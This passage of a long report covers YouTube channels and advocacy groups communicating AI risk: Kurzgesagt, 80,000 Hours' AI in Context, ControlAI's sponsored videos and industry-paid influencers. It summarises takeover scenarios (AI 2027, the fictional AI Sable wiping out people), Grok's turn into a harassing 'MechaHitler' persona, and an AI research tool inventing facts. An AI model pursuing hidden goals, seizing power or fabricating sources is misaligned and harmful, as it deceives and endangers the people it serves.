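The narrator ends the 2024 film by promising more videos on possible AI futures. On 7 October 2025, Kurzgesagt published a video about the present, *AI Slop Is Killing Our Channel*. AI slop is cheap, mass-produced content made with AI.

The team had tried using AI to research brown dwarfs, which are objects with masses between those of planets and stars. According to the transcript in InfoCaptor's *AI Slop Is Killing Our Channel*, some of the results were correct, some were poorly sourced and some were invented. One supposedly credible source was an article that cited no sources, which a detection tool rated a 72 percent match for AI writing. Such tools make mistakes, but the lack of sources was reason enough to reject the article. The narrator puts the number of confirmed AI news sites at well over 1,200, compared with 790 cited for the 2024 film.

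Kurzgesagt also fears for its own future. It says that if AI takes most of people's attention, "channels like ours will become unfeasible" (quoted in duncan.dev's *kurzgesagt on ai slop*). It promises that its videos will always remain human-made, according to TheTVDB's synopsis of *AI Slop Is Killing Our Channel* (2025).

Kurzgesagt had moved from warning about what AI may become to warning about what it already does. In 2024 AI-generated content and propaganda got a few sentences before the narrator turned to AGI, and a year later they filled a whole video. Both warnings can be true, but someone who has just watched an AI invent facts about brown dwarfs may find superintelligence harder to imagine. Kurzgesagt also has a direct commercial interest in the second warning, since AI slop competes with it for viewers.

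YouTube's efforts against AI slop also hurt Kurzgesagt in 2026. By June, YouTube had terminated 16 channels with a combined 4.7 billion views, as Constantin (2026) reported in *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators*. That summer, its automated system mistook a Kurzgesagt video about superpredators for AI-generated content, according to Bug's *YouTubeov udar na AI slop donio kolateralne žrtve*. Viewers clicked on the video as often as usual and reacted well, but YouTube hardly recommended it, and it became the channel's worst-performing video in about ten years.

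### Borrowing an audience or building one

The superpredator video shows that even 25 million subscribers do not guarantee an audience, because YouTube decides whom to show a video to. Established channels normally have a large advantage, though. Kurzgesagt averages about 11 million views per video, nearly 40 times as many as Rational Animations.

Open Philanthropy funded both approaches at almost the same time. In January 2022, a month after its first contract with Kurzgesagt, it gave a separate animation studio $2,320,000 over two years to introduce viewers to effective altruism, according to Open Philanthropy's *Should We Studio — Video Production*. The grant was slightly smaller than Kurzgesagt's first contract. In October 2023 the studio received another $245,000, which Open Philanthropy called an "exit grant", according to Longterm Wiki's *Should We Studio — Video Production (2023)*.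 Exit grants normally mark the end of a funder's support, whereas Kurzgesagt got two further contracts. Open Philanthropy gave no reasons, so this is only weak evidence that it preferred to fund channels that already had an audience.

A general science channel also has to cover subjects other than AI. *Humanity's Final Invention?* was Kurzgesagt's eleventh episode of 2024, according to TheTVDB's *A.I. ‐ Humanity's Final Invention?* (2024). A specialist channel can return to AI every few weeks and answer objections, and its subscribers have chosen that subject. Most of Kurzgesagt's viewers came for something else, and few of them follow a link to read more. When *The Last Human* had 4.2 million views, 3,134 people had clicked through to an 80,000 Hours article on the long-term future, about one for every 1,300 views, and 85 of those people subscribed to the charity's newsletter.

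## AI in Context: 80,000 Hours makes cinematic documentaries

Kurzgesagt's *The Last Human* had sent a few thousand viewers to 80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people who want to work on what it considers the world's most pressing problems. For years the charity paid YouTubers to promote it. In 2025 it started its own channel, AI in Context, which makes long documentaries about the risks of advanced AI. Aric Floyd, a former actor, presents them on carefully lit sets, with interviews and graphics in between. The team expected 15,000 to 50,000 views for its first video, which had more than 10 million by March 2026.

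### Why a careers charity turned to video

In a review of its recent work, 80,000 Hours (2025) says it decided in mid-2024 to start a video programme. Its marketing team had done well with a few earlier videos about global problems, and audiences were moving from text to video. Chana Messinger arrived in February 2025 to run the programme, and Floyd joined her.

Two other decisions that year suited the project. The charity narrowed its main focus to helping people work on a safe transition to a world with AGI, so a channel about AI no longer competed with its other causes. It also cut its marketing budget from about $3 million a year to about $1 million and shifted its effort to making its own material, starting with video. Over two and a half years it had spent $4.8 million on social media ads and sponsorships of YouTubers, but when it analysed the results in the second quarter of 2025,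 it found that these were not attracting especially promising users as cheaply as it wanted.

The advertising money would have paid for 30 documentaries at the cost of the first. The charity cut the advertising because it had reached hundreds of millions of people but too few of the people the charity was looking for. A popular documentary can have the same problem.

80,000 Hours wants its videos to cause career changes, raise the status of ideas about AI risk and motivate people to act. Chana Messinger and Aric Floyd's launch post, *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context*, describes the intended viewers as thoughtful people who have followed AI's progress lightly and have not made up their minds. That is a much wider group than people looking for a new career.

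### From topic to launch

*Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* (Messinger, 2025) describes how the team works. The team keeps a running list of dozens of possible topics and looks for stories it can attach technical points to. Choosing the first topic took almost no time, and choosing the second took one to three weeks. Writing takes three or four weeks, the main shoot about three days, and editing four and a half weeks. The first video took about nine weeks and the second about eleven.

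Scripting is the bottleneck. A script needs solid research, a strong opening and a storyline with room for the technical material, and outside advisers check it. The writers were still changing the first two scripts at the last minute, which led to reshoots and extra voice-over. They allowed much more writing time for the third video, which came out more than five months after the second. Messinger had said that anything slower than one video every three months seemed bad to her, given the chance that powerful AI arrives soon.

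By then the director and editor, Phoebe Brooks, had joined full-time, and the team planned to have three people write scripts in parallel. In May 2026, Koehler advertised for a part-time writer to work alongside Floyd at $30 to $60 an hour and for a full-time assistant to keep his projects moving.

The videos' cinematic look was partly luck. The team had aimed for a simpler explainer style, but Brooks came from film, and she and Floyd worked with a hired crew in rented studios. Some YouTube commenters guessed that Floyd was AI-generated because he seemed too perfect. For the second video, the team rented a large industrial studio in the San Francisco Bay Area and spent more on crew, travel and props, though Messinger later thought some of this spending was unnecessary.

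The team prefers to launch on a Wednesday so it has the rest of the week to test titles and thumbnails. YouTube lets channels show different versions to different viewers and compare the results. The team makes dozens of thumbnails per video, most of them after launch, and runs each test for about six hours because the ranking at three hours often changes. It usually keeps the title the same while testing thumbnails, so it can tell which change made the difference. Large text and graphs have done well. The team once ran paid ads before launch to pick a winner, but the results were not very predictive.

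### The first two videos compared

"We're Not Ready for Superintelligence", released on 9 July 2025, retells the scenario *AI 2027*. "If you remember one AI disaster, make it this one" followed on 2 October and is about Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. *The day Elon Musk's AI became a Nazi* describes how Grok turned one day in 2025 from a fairly neutral commentator into a sexually harassing troll with Nazi views that called itself MechaHitler. Messinger published these figures for the two videos in late December 2025.

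| | AI 2027 video | MechaHitler video |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Watch hours | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Average view duration | 29% | 35% |
| Likes | 363,413 | 156,203 |
| New subscribers | about 197,000 | about 50,000 |
| Views from outside YouTube | 4% | 1.1% |
| Direct costs | about $50,000 | about $64,000 |
| Total cost with staff time | about $160,000 | about $174,000 |

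The first video drew more views than the second on most days even after both were out, so its head start of almost three months does not explain the gap. The second did worse only at reaching people. They clicked on it more often when YouTube offered it, watched a larger share of it, and were more likely to press "like". Messinger suggests that it was less novel and less shareable, and that its story trails off in the second half.

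The subject probably explains much of the first video's success. The BBC World Service made its own video about *AI 2027*, which did far better than its videos usually do, and the YouTuber Mithuna Yoganathan got 8.1 times her average audience with one. Neither had AI in Context's sets or presenter. 80,000 Hours also helped its video at the start by announcing it to about 500,000 newsletter subscribers. But the click-through rate rose after that first wave, so the strangers to whom YouTube showed the video were even more likely to click on it than the charity's own readers.

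Hank Green told his followers to watch the MechaHitler video twice so that YouTube would show it to everyone. Many commenters said they had subscribed because of him, but Messinger could see no clear effect on views.

Both videos kept gaining views. 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* gives the second over three million. Koehler's post of May 2026 repeats the team's round figures from March, more than 10 million views for the first video and more than 3 million for the second. The MechaHitler video had also won a Webby, an award for work on the internet.

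### What a watch hour costs

Messinger puts the cost of a watch hour at $0.11 for the first video and $0.39 for the second. The first figure matches her totals, but the second is slightly low, because $174,000 divided by 419,000 hours is $0.42. She warns that she drafted parts of the retrospective with an AI model and that some mistakes may remain, but this one is too small to affect any decision.

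The staff costs are less certain. Both totals include about $110,000 for 450 hours of staff time, or $244 an hour. That rate would come to more than $400,000 over a full-time year, well above the highest salary in Koehler's post ($253,000), so it is generous. But the number of hours looks low, since 450 hours over nine weeks is little more than one full-time job. Messinger did not ask her colleagues how long they had spent on the second video and assumed the same 450 hours, although production took two weeks longer. If staff time grew in proportion to production time, the second video cost about $198,000, or $0.47 per watch hour. Doubling the staff time on the first video would raise its cost to $0.19 per watch hour, which is still very cheap.

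The watch time of the second video is also in doubt. One reader of the retrospective calculated from the percentages that the average view lasted about 10 minutes for the first video and 13.5 minutes for the second. Dividing watch hours by views gives 9.4 and 9.3 minutes, so the two methods give similar results for the first video but not for the second. If 13.5 minutes is right, people watched the MechaHitler video for about 607,000 hours, and each hour of viewing cost $0.29.

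### What a watch hour is worth

For comparison, 80,000 Hours as a whole spent $10.38 million in 2024, and people spent 578,733 hours with its content, according to its review. That is about $18 an hour. People spent more than twice as many hours watching the AI 2027 video alone, at well under a hundredth of the cost per hour.

However, an hour of watching YouTube may be worth much less to the charity than an hour of reading its website. Messinger says that viewers are less likely to be the people it wants to reach and that watching is more passive than reading. But most viewers would never have found 80,000 Hours otherwise. She thinks an hour of watching could reasonably be valued at anywhere from a third to a three-hundredth of an hour of reading. Dividing the costs per watch hour from her totals by these fractions gives the costs per equivalent reading hour.

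| Value of a watch hour | AI 2027 video | MechaHitler video |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 of a reading hour | $0.34 | $1.25 |
| 1/30 of a reading hour | $3.43 | $12.46 |
| 1/300 of a reading hour | $34 | $125 |

If an hour spent watching the first video is worth a third of an hour spent reading the charity's website, the video's 1.4 million viewing hours equal almost three years of reading on the site at its 2024 level. If it is worth a three-hundredth, they equal about 11 days.

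Messinger writes that even the lowest estimate leaves the cost near the cheap end of what 80,000 Hours considers worthwhile in its other programmes, though she does not publish that range. Compared with the charity's average of $18, the first video is better value if a watch hour is worth at least 1/157 of a reading hour, and the second if it is worth at least 1/43. This rough test favours the videos, because the $18 also pays for advising calls and a job board, and most of the hours were podcast listening. The first video looks like a good purchase under all but the most pessimistic assumptions, but the case for the second depends much more on who was watching.

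The team has no good data on who watches its videos or on whether the videos change what viewers do, including whether any of them change career. A reader who works on evidence about animal advocacy asked what the team was evaluating for. She noted that her field has many documentaries and no clear evidence that they are a cost-effective way to help animals. Messinger agreed that choosing a measure of success was her team's biggest open question. The cost comparison that ranked Rational Animations eighth had already proposed such a measure in September 2025, the quality-adjusted viewer-minute (QAVM), which multiplies viewing time by judgements about audience, fidelity and message.

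### The scenario behind the first video

*AI 2027* is a mixture of forecast and short story from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who had commented on Kurzgesagt's script while at OpenAI. In the story, companies build AI agents that take over more and more of the work of improving AI. People lose jobs, governments tighten security, and the systems turn out to have goals their makers did not intend. The developers must choose whether to slow down or race ahead. Racing ends in human extinction, and even the better ending leaves power more concentrated than ever.

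Floyd walks viewers through this story, and the video includes an interview with Kokotajlo. 80,000 Hours' *The AI 2027 scenario and what it means* (2025) gives the charity's reasons for taking the scenario seriously: Kokotajlo's forecasts from 2021 had held up well, his co-author Eli Lifland is among the world's top forecasters, and the authors drew on research and dozens of wargames, in which people act out how events might unfold. These are reasons to listen to the authors, but they do not support any particular step in the story. Even a forecaster with an excellent record can be wrong about an unprecedented development.

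### A story in place of an argument

Matt Reardon's main criticism of the first video was that it does not make an argument. It shows one event leading to another without giving viewers the premises they would need to judge how likely each event is. He thought the MechaHitler video did better. Its subject gave it an advantage, because the video could start from a real failure and anyone can check what Grok wrote.

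*AI 2027* itself had already drawn a more general objection. A story is no evidence for its own conclusion because, as *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation* points out, anyone can write another with a different ending. The forecasting models published with *AI 2027* were meant to supply the evidence, but the same post calls them faulty and suggests that most readers haven't examined them closely. Most viewers of a half-hour video will have examined them even less.

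Another critic, on the EA Forum, listed caveats that the video should have put in the foreground:

- The scenario depends on its authors' personal judgements. A viewer who does not share those judgements, or trust them, has no particular reason to accept the conclusion.
- According to critics of the timeline model, the authors' modelling choices largely determine its headline result, whatever data go into it.
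- The forecast leans on a graph by METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete. The staff who made the graph attach limits to it that people who extrapolate from it often leave out.

The same critic thought the video gave the impression that most experts accept the scenario's assumptions. Surveys from before and around its release suggest otherwise. In one from 2025, 76 percent of AI experts thought existing approaches were unlikely to scale to AGI, and the 2047 date from the 2023 AI Impacts survey is 20 years later than the scenario's. AI has advanced a good deal since those surveys, so they are better evidence of what a fair summary of expert opinion would have been in July 2025 than of whether the scenario is wrong.

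Sympathetic readers also wanted the uncertainty to be more visible. In *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) regrets that the scenario hides its warning of a backlash in places such as its first footnote. MIRI adds that nobody associated with the project puts the chance of transformative AI within twenty years above 95 percent. A viewer who remembers only the year in the title will think the authors are far more confident than that.

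80,000 Hours says the video covers some criticisms and counterarguments, so the dispute is about how prominent they are, not whether the video includes any. Prominence matters a lot here because the video runs 34 minutes and the average viewer leaves after about ten, so any caveat in the last two thirds reaches a much smaller audience than the opening does.

Some people reacted as the critics feared. One forum reader showed the video to acquaintances, who dismissed the channel as more AI hype and doom. The sceptical hosts of the podcast Increments devoted an episode, *Disbelieving AI 2027*, to rebutting the video as part of the hype about AGI. The usual complaints from YouTube commenters were that it was speculative or alarmist, that it framed events as a contest between the United States and China, and that it overrated language models. But 97.3 percent of the people who rated the video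 liked it. That figure mostly reflects people who chose to watch, so it doesn't show how many others saw the title and decided not to.

### Why the makers began with a story

Messinger and Floyd wrote in their launch post that they wanted a story a wide audience would have reason to watch before it knew or trusted the channel. They had considered a video on why AI might pose an existential risk, but thought it would depend more on trust that a new channel had not yet earned. Messinger later added that a story keeps people watching.

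A reader replied that the opposite seemed true to him. He argued that viewers have to trust the presenter more to accept a set of specific predictions than an abstract model, because a model's assumptions are explicit and it leaves room for other explanations. Both views are plausible, since viewers need little trust to start watching a story but a great deal to believe it. The viewing figures support the makers' view about getting people to watch, but the makers have no data on whether viewers believed the story.

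Each vivid detail added to a scenario can make it more convincing, but also makes it less likely to come true exactly as told. An argument without a story avoids this problem but may lose its audience. One commenter who had already read *AI 2027* said the video moved them emotionally in a way the text had not. The video's makers wanted this effect, but it worries their critics.

### The third video takes on the whole argument

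By the time the team planned its third video, it had accepted part of the criticism. *If someone builds it, does everyone die?* (80,000 Hours, 2026) describes the team's first two videos as "circling the big idea without hitting it head-on". That idea, taken from Yudkowsky and Soares' book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is that the current path to superintelligence will kill everyone. Messinger and Floyd (2026) announced the third video on 10 March in *New Video*, saying they wanted to go through at least one complete argument for fearing a loss of control over AI.

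They also let people disagree on camera. Floyd interviewed Soares for five hours, most of which the team cut. He also spoke to US congressman Bill Foster, former Trump AI adviser Dean Ball and podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who hold a range of views on the book. Floyd tells viewers where the team agrees and disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares. The reading list in 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* includes critiques of the book by the philosophers Joe Carlsmith and Will MacAskill, and an essay titled "Unfalsifiable stories of doom".

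That title shows how hard it was to avoid the first dispute. One of the book's three parts is a story about a fictional AI called Sable, and critics object that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on parables where readers expect evidence. The team adapted Sable's story for the screen, but paired it with an argument and linked to research on what current AI systems can do.

The mixture did not work for everyone. One forum reader praised the production but thought the video might be too technical for a general audience, and asked whether the team had tested it on one. Another could not follow how Sable's virus stopped its competitors, or why Sable went on to wipe people out. Frost and Miotti's script for Rational Animations left the same gap. A story can easily show an AI taking power, but the reason it would want to, instrumental convergence, has to be explained.

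80,000 Hours' *Our videos* listed these three long videos in April 2026. Koehler's post a month later gives view counts for the first two and does not mention the third.

### Where the videos send viewers

In the week the first video was released, one critic followed the link at its end to 80,000 Hours. A prominent link there led to careers and then to the charity's job board, where three of the top five vacancies were at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which are trying to build AGI. Assuming that one in a hundred viewers considered changing careers, he expected tens of thousands to take the same route. The charity had an article on whether to work at such companies, but it was much harder to find. He asked 80,000 Hours to mark these jobs as high-risk and send applicants through the article first.

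A staff member who works on the job board replied that it does not advertise work on making the leading companies' AI more capable, and lists only jobs the charity believes will do good. That answer did not satisfy people who think safety work inside these companies mainly improves their image. But a charity that expects AGI to arrive anyway has a coherent reason to want careful people working at them. The critic's suggestion about the article would have little downside under either view.

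By contrast, another viewer said the first video left them feeling that there was nothing they could do, and thought students graduating after 2027 might feel this more strongly. In December 2025, Messinger wrote that the team wanted viewers to do something but was still not sure what. For the third video, the team built a new page that sorts people by whether they need more background, more skills or a job in the field. One reader liked the page but said it lacked suggestions for people who would rather donate or meet others than change careers.

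## Advocacy groups that sponsor science channels

The AI in Context team was unsure what to ask of its viewers, but ControlAI, a British nonprofit, asks people to write to the politicians who represent them. It wants governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence. According to its home page, *Superintelligent AI*, superintelligence could arrive before 2030, and nobody knows how to control it.

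ControlAI has almost no audience of its own. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in April 2026 that all the videos on the group's YouTube channel had drawn just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026. A video it paid another creator to make in 2025 drew 1.6 million views, and an episode it sponsored on SciShow, Hank Green's science channel, drew 1.8 million. Each got about 200 times as many views as ControlAI's whole channel, but their value for money can't be judged without the prices.

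ControlAI (2026) counts 14 videos from December 2024 to January 2026 made with creators who have more than 20 million subscribers in total. One person can subscribe to several of these channels, and many subscribers never see a given video, so the number of people reached could be much smaller. ControlAI's film with Rational Animations came out during this period. AI safety groups have also approached the hosts of Veritasium, a science channel with more than 20 million subscribers, and Catherine Goetze, who gives tips on TikTok about using AI.

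Such a deal gives the sponsor a trusted presenter as well as views. Viewers who would ignore an unknown campaign group may listen to someone they have watched for years, so it is important to know who wrote the script.

### What the sponsor pays for

ControlAI pays for videos about its own cause, so it wants viewers to take away the argument itself. By contrast, Brilliant, which sponsored Kurzgesagt's film on superintelligence, sells courses whether or not viewers believe the film.

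YouTube's *Watching videos with branded content, sponsorships & endorsements* distinguishes sponsorships, which generally promote a company's brand, message or product without building it into the content, from videos in which the payer's message is part of the content. The SciShow episode fits the second definition, although nearly everyone calls it sponsored. *Hank Green And The Fantastical Tales of God AIs* (2025), a blog post on fromjason.xyz, makes the same point: "The video itself is the advertisement."

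ControlAI says it briefs creators and helps them produce educational content, which could mean anything from answering questions to supplying a script. It helped write Rational Animations' script, but it is unclear whether it had a similar role at SciShow or could reject a finished episode. Kurzgesagt tells viewers that every deal it signs rules out editorial influence. A published rule like this would make clear who has the final say, though even a creator with full control has some reason to please a sponsor who might pay again.

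YouTube requires creators who take money for a video to select a paid promotion button, and then puts a label at the beginning of the video, according to its help page *Add branded content restrictions & disclosure labels*. Creators and their partners remain responsible for obeying the law. *Sponsorships, Affiliates & AI* (2025), a legal guide for creators from Terms.Law, warns that the label does not replace the disclosure required by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. Creators still need to tell viewers clearly, in speech or on screen, especially when the sponsor's brand runs through the whole video. The FTC's rules deal mainly with advertising for products and services, so it is less clear how they apply to a nonprofit that pays for a video that makes an argument.

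YouTube also plans to label deals that creators fail to declare, according to PPC Land's *YouTube will label brand deals that creators fail to disclose*, but it has not explained what its automated system checks for. The system could probably detect a discount code more easily than a paid opinion. A label also shows only that somebody paid, and viewers of a video like SciShow's would want to know who wrote it as well.

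### Messages to lawmakers

ControlAI's website has a tool for contacting representatives. ControlAI says that by January 2026, more than 30,000 people in the United States and Britain had used its tools to send lawmakers over 160,000 messages about the risk of extinction.

These totals include everyone who used the tools, however they heard about them, so the number who came from a video can't be determined from them. Even if all 30,000 had come from the two biggest videos, which had 3.4 million views between them, that would be about one person for every 113 views. The real rate was presumably lower, because ControlAI had a dozen other videos and several other ways to reach people.

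Siliconversations, a channel with a far smaller audience than Rational Animations, seems to have done better for its size. Someone comparing AI safety creators, who had talked to people at ControlAI, said one of its videos led to 2,000 emails from 80,000 views, or one email for every 40 views. The same person said the channel's videos about emailing representatives had produced many more emails than the Rational Animations film. If those who wrote sent five emails each, like the average user of ControlAI's tools, about 400 people took part, or one for every 200 views.

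The likely reason is that the creator devoted the whole video to getting people to write, instead of explaining AI risk and adding a link. If so, a sponsor that wants viewers to send messages should not judge its videos by views. But viewers who send nothing may still remember the argument, and a video that explains the risk well could be better at making it memorable.

It is harder to tell whether the messages changed anything. ControlAI says that more than 110 British lawmakers supported its campaign by January 2026, and its website now puts the number at over 125. The group partly credits the thousands of messages lawmakers received. But it also briefs lawmakers in person, and says that about half of those it briefs in Britain go on to support the campaign. The messages may have helped ControlAI get those meetings, or the meetings may have been enough without them.

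A commenter on *The spectre haunting the AI safety community* considered the signatures weak evidence of success. Of the 112 lawmakers who had signed by then, the commenter counted 35 members of the House of Commons, which has 650 seats. The rest sat in the House of Lords or in the Welsh, Scottish and Northern Irish legislatures.

The text they signed is also much milder than ControlAI's goal of banning superintelligence, and a lawmaker who opposes a ban could still sign it. The signatories note that prominent people have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, state that superintelligent systems would compromise security, and ask Britain to introduce the binding regulation it has promised.

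An amendment by Alex Sobel, an MP who supports the campaign, is stronger evidence of influence because an amendment takes more work than a signature. It would let a minister order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency. Sobel drafted it with ControlAI's input, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, and 11 MPs co-sponsored it, including Labour, Conservative and Plaid Cymru members. But it is still only a proposal, and it came from ControlAI's direct work with politicians, which the group could have done without sponsoring any videos.

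### The SciShow episode and a missing word

In "We've Lost Control of AI", Green warns of a catastrophe, relying largely on the testimony of people he calls leading AI experts. He draws on material from Anthropic, ControlAI and the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, and ends by recommending ControlAI. SciShow's video description encourages viewers to sign up for ControlAI's campaign tools. This account comes from fromjason.xyz, whose author watched the episode three times and disliked it.

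Citing experts can show that a worry is not confined to cranks, but it does little to explain why a machine would become dangerous, which viewers need to know to judge the claim for themselves. It also depends heavily on quoting the experts accurately, and the most specific complaint about the episode concerns a quotation.

Green's source was the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety published in May 2023. It begins, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Besides Hinton, the signatories include Bill Gates and the heads of several AI companies, among them Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Green reads the statement almost word for word but leaves out "extinction", which is also missing from the episode's description.

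Without the word "extinction", a viewer could think of lost jobs or fake news, which many people already accept as risks. Green hid the unusual part of the signatories' claim, and a group that exists to prevent extinction paid for the video. He did not exaggerate their alarm, since anyone who considers preventing extinction from AI a global priority would presumably accept the weaker sentence too.

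fromjason.xyz suggests several possible motives. Green may have wanted to spare his viewers anxiety, or he may have been embarrassed. The least flattering suggestion is that he wanted them worried enough to visit ControlAI's website, but not so worried that they asked awkward questions. That last theory has a weakness, because ControlAI used "extinction" three times on the page the link led to, including in the first sentence. People who went on to join the campaign could hardly miss what it was about. The omission matters more for the much larger number who watched the episode and never clicked.

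ControlAI is also an unlikely source of the softer wording. It says it informs lawmakers about extinction "without mincing words", and it has backed a video called "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You". Either side could still have decided that a general science audience needed a gentler approach.

Green was right to describe the 2023 statement as signed by Nobel Prize winners. Hinton and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, both signed it and won Nobel Prizes the following year. The blog post on fromjason.xyz is also wrong that Green confused the statement with another document, the Global Call for AI Red Lines.

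The post's criticism of the statement's brevity is better. The statement contains no date, mechanism or policy, so people with very different views could sign it. That helped attract signatures, but signing it does not show support for ControlAI's ban. Two of the signatories, Altman and Amodei, run companies that are trying to build the kind of AI ControlAI wants to prohibit.

In his statement for The Philadelphia Inquirer's article, Green leaned towards calling the idea that AI would kill us "silly". He also described himself as a very optimistic person and the technology as "very weird". He said that he took all the points of view seriously, and pointed to recent unsponsored interviews on his personal channel with guests including Senator Bernie Sanders, Nate Soares and critics of AI companies' hype.

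Green's reply is a fair defence of his work as a whole, because someone who watched all of it would hear several sides. Someone who saw only the SciShow episode would not, and it would have been easy to mention his doubts there. His reply also shows that a sponsored creator need not share the sponsor's conclusion, so his participation doesn't imply that he endorses everything ControlAI believes.

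### Do the warnings help AI companies?

Carl Brown, who runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, thinks ControlAI acts like "a propaganda arm of the AI industry". The website fromjason.xyz agrees. In 2023, AI executives toured Washington and Europe asking for limited regulation, and several of them signed the Statement on AI Risk soon afterwards. The website argues that they hoped for licensing rules that would shut out open-source models, which anyone can download and run, because these compete with their companies' paid products.

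ControlAI wants national laws against superintelligence and international agreements modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, with inspections and sanctions. These aims fit poorly with the suspicion, reasonable in 2023, that executives who asked for rules wanted ones that suited them. OpenAI would gain little from paying for a campaign to outlaw its main ambition. The worry about open source still applies, because a ban would also bind independent developers, and large companies could more easily afford any inspections.

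The industry has since spent money attacking AI safety advocates. This is further evidence against the theory, because a company that wanted the public to fear extinction would have little reason to attack those who spread the fear. Super PACs are American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that those backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with Donald Trump call AI safety advocates "doomers" who hold back American progress. After somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home, industry figures including Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, blamed the rhetoric of such people.

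Anthropic is a harder case because the same super PACs claim that regulation would favour it, and its early investors included Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, two of the AI safety movement's most influential donors. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* reports that Anthropic is the only disclosed donor to Public First Action, a group that opposes the super PACs. At least one large AI company therefore pays for political work that its rivals oppose. This does not connect Anthropic to ControlAI, but fromjason.xyz complains that ControlAI's funding is opaque. A full list of ControlAI's donors would answer that complaint better than arguments about motives.

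In another reply, *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, the blogger thezvi argues that companies using extinction as marketing would not discourage their employees from talking about it, and that worried employees would not keep resigning in order to speak. Palisade Research published interviews about existential risk with people from AI companies, most of them former employees. The argument has some force, but a company could want publicity about its technology's power and still prefer that its chief executive do the talking.

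Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who co-wrote *AI 2027*, denies that safety advocates warn about AI to help AI companies. But he sees "a real risk" that many of them are too close to the companies and too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt the companies. This is more plausible than a secret marketing campaign, because friendships and shared workplaces can influence people without anyone planning it. ControlAI is one of the groups least open to this criticism because it calls for a ban.

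Other critics object mainly that warnings of an AI apocalypse crowd out other problems. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, calls the apocalypse a "ghost story" that diverts attention from the problem regulation needs to solve. The website fromjason.xyz points to AI's environmental damage and its use against marginalised people, and prefers the Red Lines document, which lists disinformation, mass unemployment and human rights violations. But Red Lines also warns that AI could soon far surpass human abilities and make engineered pandemics more likely. Its signatories evidently saw no need to choose between present and future harms, though a lawmaker with time for only one AI bill might have to.

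ControlAI asks people to write to lawmakers because it thinks governments can prevent superintelligence. In a critical video about SciShow, Kurzgesagt and the science presenter Kyle Hill, a software professional accuses such channels of presenting godlike AI as inevitable. That criticism does not apply to ControlAI, whether or not it is fair to the channels.

### Creators who turned the money down

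ControlAI also suggested a collaboration to Brown, who says he then researched the group and did not like what he saw. He might have earned money by keeping quiet, which is a reason to think his criticism is sincere, though not that it is correct.

In September 2026, Sabine Hossenfelder, a physicist with a popular science channel, publicly refused money for AI risk videos, and the channel House of El then did the same. It is unclear who made the two offers or on what terms, so the refusals are no evidence about ControlAI's contracts or how much control AI safety sponsors generally demand.

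Refusals matter for how viewers interpret the videos that get made. A sponsor that asks many creators will end up with those who find its message acceptable. Somebody who sees several science channels warn about AI in the same year may take this for independent agreement, even though one organisation paid for some of the videos and the creators who declined mostly said nothing. Clear sponsorship labels help viewers notice the shared funding, but they don't show that other creators declined.

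### Influencers who promote the industry's side

The other side also pays creators, apparently with much less disclosure. In November 2026, Philip Dowdell reported in Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* that more than 80 influencers on X had probably taken money to promote articles about AI. Some articles defended Nvidia's chip sales to China, while others attacked "AI doomers" or accused Anthropic and OpenAI of being "woke". Most of the posts did not mention a sponsor.

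Dowdell inferred the payments from the links. Each link sent readers through an intermediate address that recorded the influencer and the campaign before forwarding them to the article. Many of the final addresses named Urban Legend, an influencer marketing firm, as the source of the visit. WIRED had earlier reported that the firm pays creators for each click or action, and in its 2023 terms the firm promises fees for results tracked this way. Dowdell found at least two dozen campaigns about AI. Urban Legend declined to comment.

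This is good evidence that Urban Legend ran the campaigns, but much weaker evidence of who hired it. One post carried an advertising disclosure and named Build American AI, a policy group that does not have to reveal its donors. Other campaigns promoted articles by an adviser to Innovation Council Action, a group linked to David Sacks. Some posts clearly served Nvidia's interests, but that does not prove Nvidia paid for them. Three of the promoted articles were cautious or pro-safety, so the firm's clients may not all have been on the same side.

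The clearest spending figures are for Build American AI's ordinary ads. According to Transformer, the group had spent $500,000 to $600,000 on them by early March 2026, and they had drawn 10 to 12 million views. The group used the ads to ask people for their contact details to help the American AI industry "beat China", then described the more than 500,000 who signed up as grassroots supporters. If the ads produced the whole list, each name cost about a dollar. Brad Carson, who helps lead Public First Action, dismissed the list as "vaporware".

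Build American AI's list is more than 16 times the size of ControlAI's count of people who contacted lawmakers, but joining a list takes much less effort than contacting a lawmaker. The list's value is partly symbolic, because it lets lobbyists claim to speak for ordinary voters. ControlAI uses its 160,000 messages in much the same way.

Build American AI also has far richer backers. By the end of 2025 it had received $500,000 from Leading the Future, a super PAC that has raised at least $50 million. The super PAC's donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the AI company Perplexity, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna. These sums show how much the group's backers could spend, but most of the money was not for influencers.

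Some of the industry's support may come from accounts that hide their purpose. In *A Pro-AI Super PAC’s Secret Meme Sockpuppets*, Lorenz and Johnston link Leading the Future to several accounts that mock its opponents. One, called "Doomers are dumb", appeared ten days after Build American AI filed its founding papers. It posted generic jokes until the group began campaigning publicly in October, then turned to AI. The timing suggests a connection but does not prove one by itself. Johnston also runs the Midas Project, a watchdog that criticizes AI companies and publishes Model Republic, so the two investigations are not independent.

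## Funding and training independent creators

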